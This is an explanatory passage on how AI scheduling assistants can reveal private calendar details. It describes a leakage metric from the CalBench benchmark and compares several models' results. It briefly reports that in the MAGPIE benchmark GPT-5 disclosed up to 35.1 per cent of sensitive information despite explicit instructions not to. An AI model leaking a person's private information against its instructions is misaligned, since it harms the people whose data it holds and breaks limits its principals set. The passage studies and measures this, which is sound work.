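Ben's assistant only needs to know when Ana is free, so replacing "hospital appointment" with "dentist" or "busy" would not change which times are possible. The yes-or-no method also hides six of the eight slots, but it requires one extra exchange. Over time, even a list of free and busy slots can suggest why Ana is busy. If she is unavailable at the same hour every week for two months, Ben's assistant might guess that she is having treatment.

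If no slot is free for both people, the assistants need more information. Ana might be able to move a haircut but not her hospital appointment. Her assistant can say that one commitment would be easy to move and the other impossible, without saying why.

In one MASBench task, five agents try to find a time that suits everyone, under instructions not to reveal their full schedules. The score depends only on whether they find one, so an agent that posted its whole calendar would lose no points.

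### Measuring what a scheduling assistant reveals

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures disclosure as well as success. Five agents, each with a private 16-slot calendar, schedule five meetings one after another, each with three participants. The agents can move some existing commitments for a penalty, but others are fixed. Every commitment has a private reason, ranging from harmless to very sensitive, which the agents never need to reveal.

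To measure what one agent learns about another's calendar, Zou and colleagues start from a belief of 0.5 that each slot is occupied, and add up how far the belief moves:

leakage = |b₁ − 0.5| + |b₂ − 0.5| + … + |b₁₆ − 0.5|

where bₖ is the belief about slot k after the exchange. If Ben's assistant becomes certain about two of Ana's slots, the leakage is 1. If it learns all eight, the leakage is 4. The formula gives the same result whether or not it also learns about the hospital, so Zou and colleagues check separately for leaked reasons. For language models, they ask each agent what it now believes and count only changes towards the truth, which probably underestimates the leakage.

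The main tests of seven models turned up no leaked reasons. This was a fairly easy test of discretion, because the agents were told not to share details with people outside a meeting and the reasons did not help with scheduling. *MAGPIE* (2025) made private information essential to the task, and GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1 per cent of the sensitive information despite explicit instructions not to.

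Zou and colleagues also ran conventional scheduling programs that exchange fixed kinds of messages. When commitments carried different penalties for being moved, a program that disclosed the penalty for every slot scheduled all the meetings, with a leakage of 12.4. A program that exchanged little more than yes-or-no answers scheduled 63 per cent of the meetings, with a leakage of 0.08. The programs also followed different rules for moving commitments, so the privacy restriction may not explain the whole difference.

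Among the language models tested, disclosing less did not always lead to worse schedules. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest leakage, at 3.5, and caused the least unnecessary disruption in the meetings it managed to schedule. GPT-5.4 Mini also leaked relatively little, at 4.6, but caused the most disruption and divided the burden least evenly. It reported when it was free about as often as the other models did, but mentioned its costs or constraints in only 6.3 per cent of messages, compared with 29.2 per cent for the others. Its teammates therefore had less evidence about which commitments would be hardest to move.
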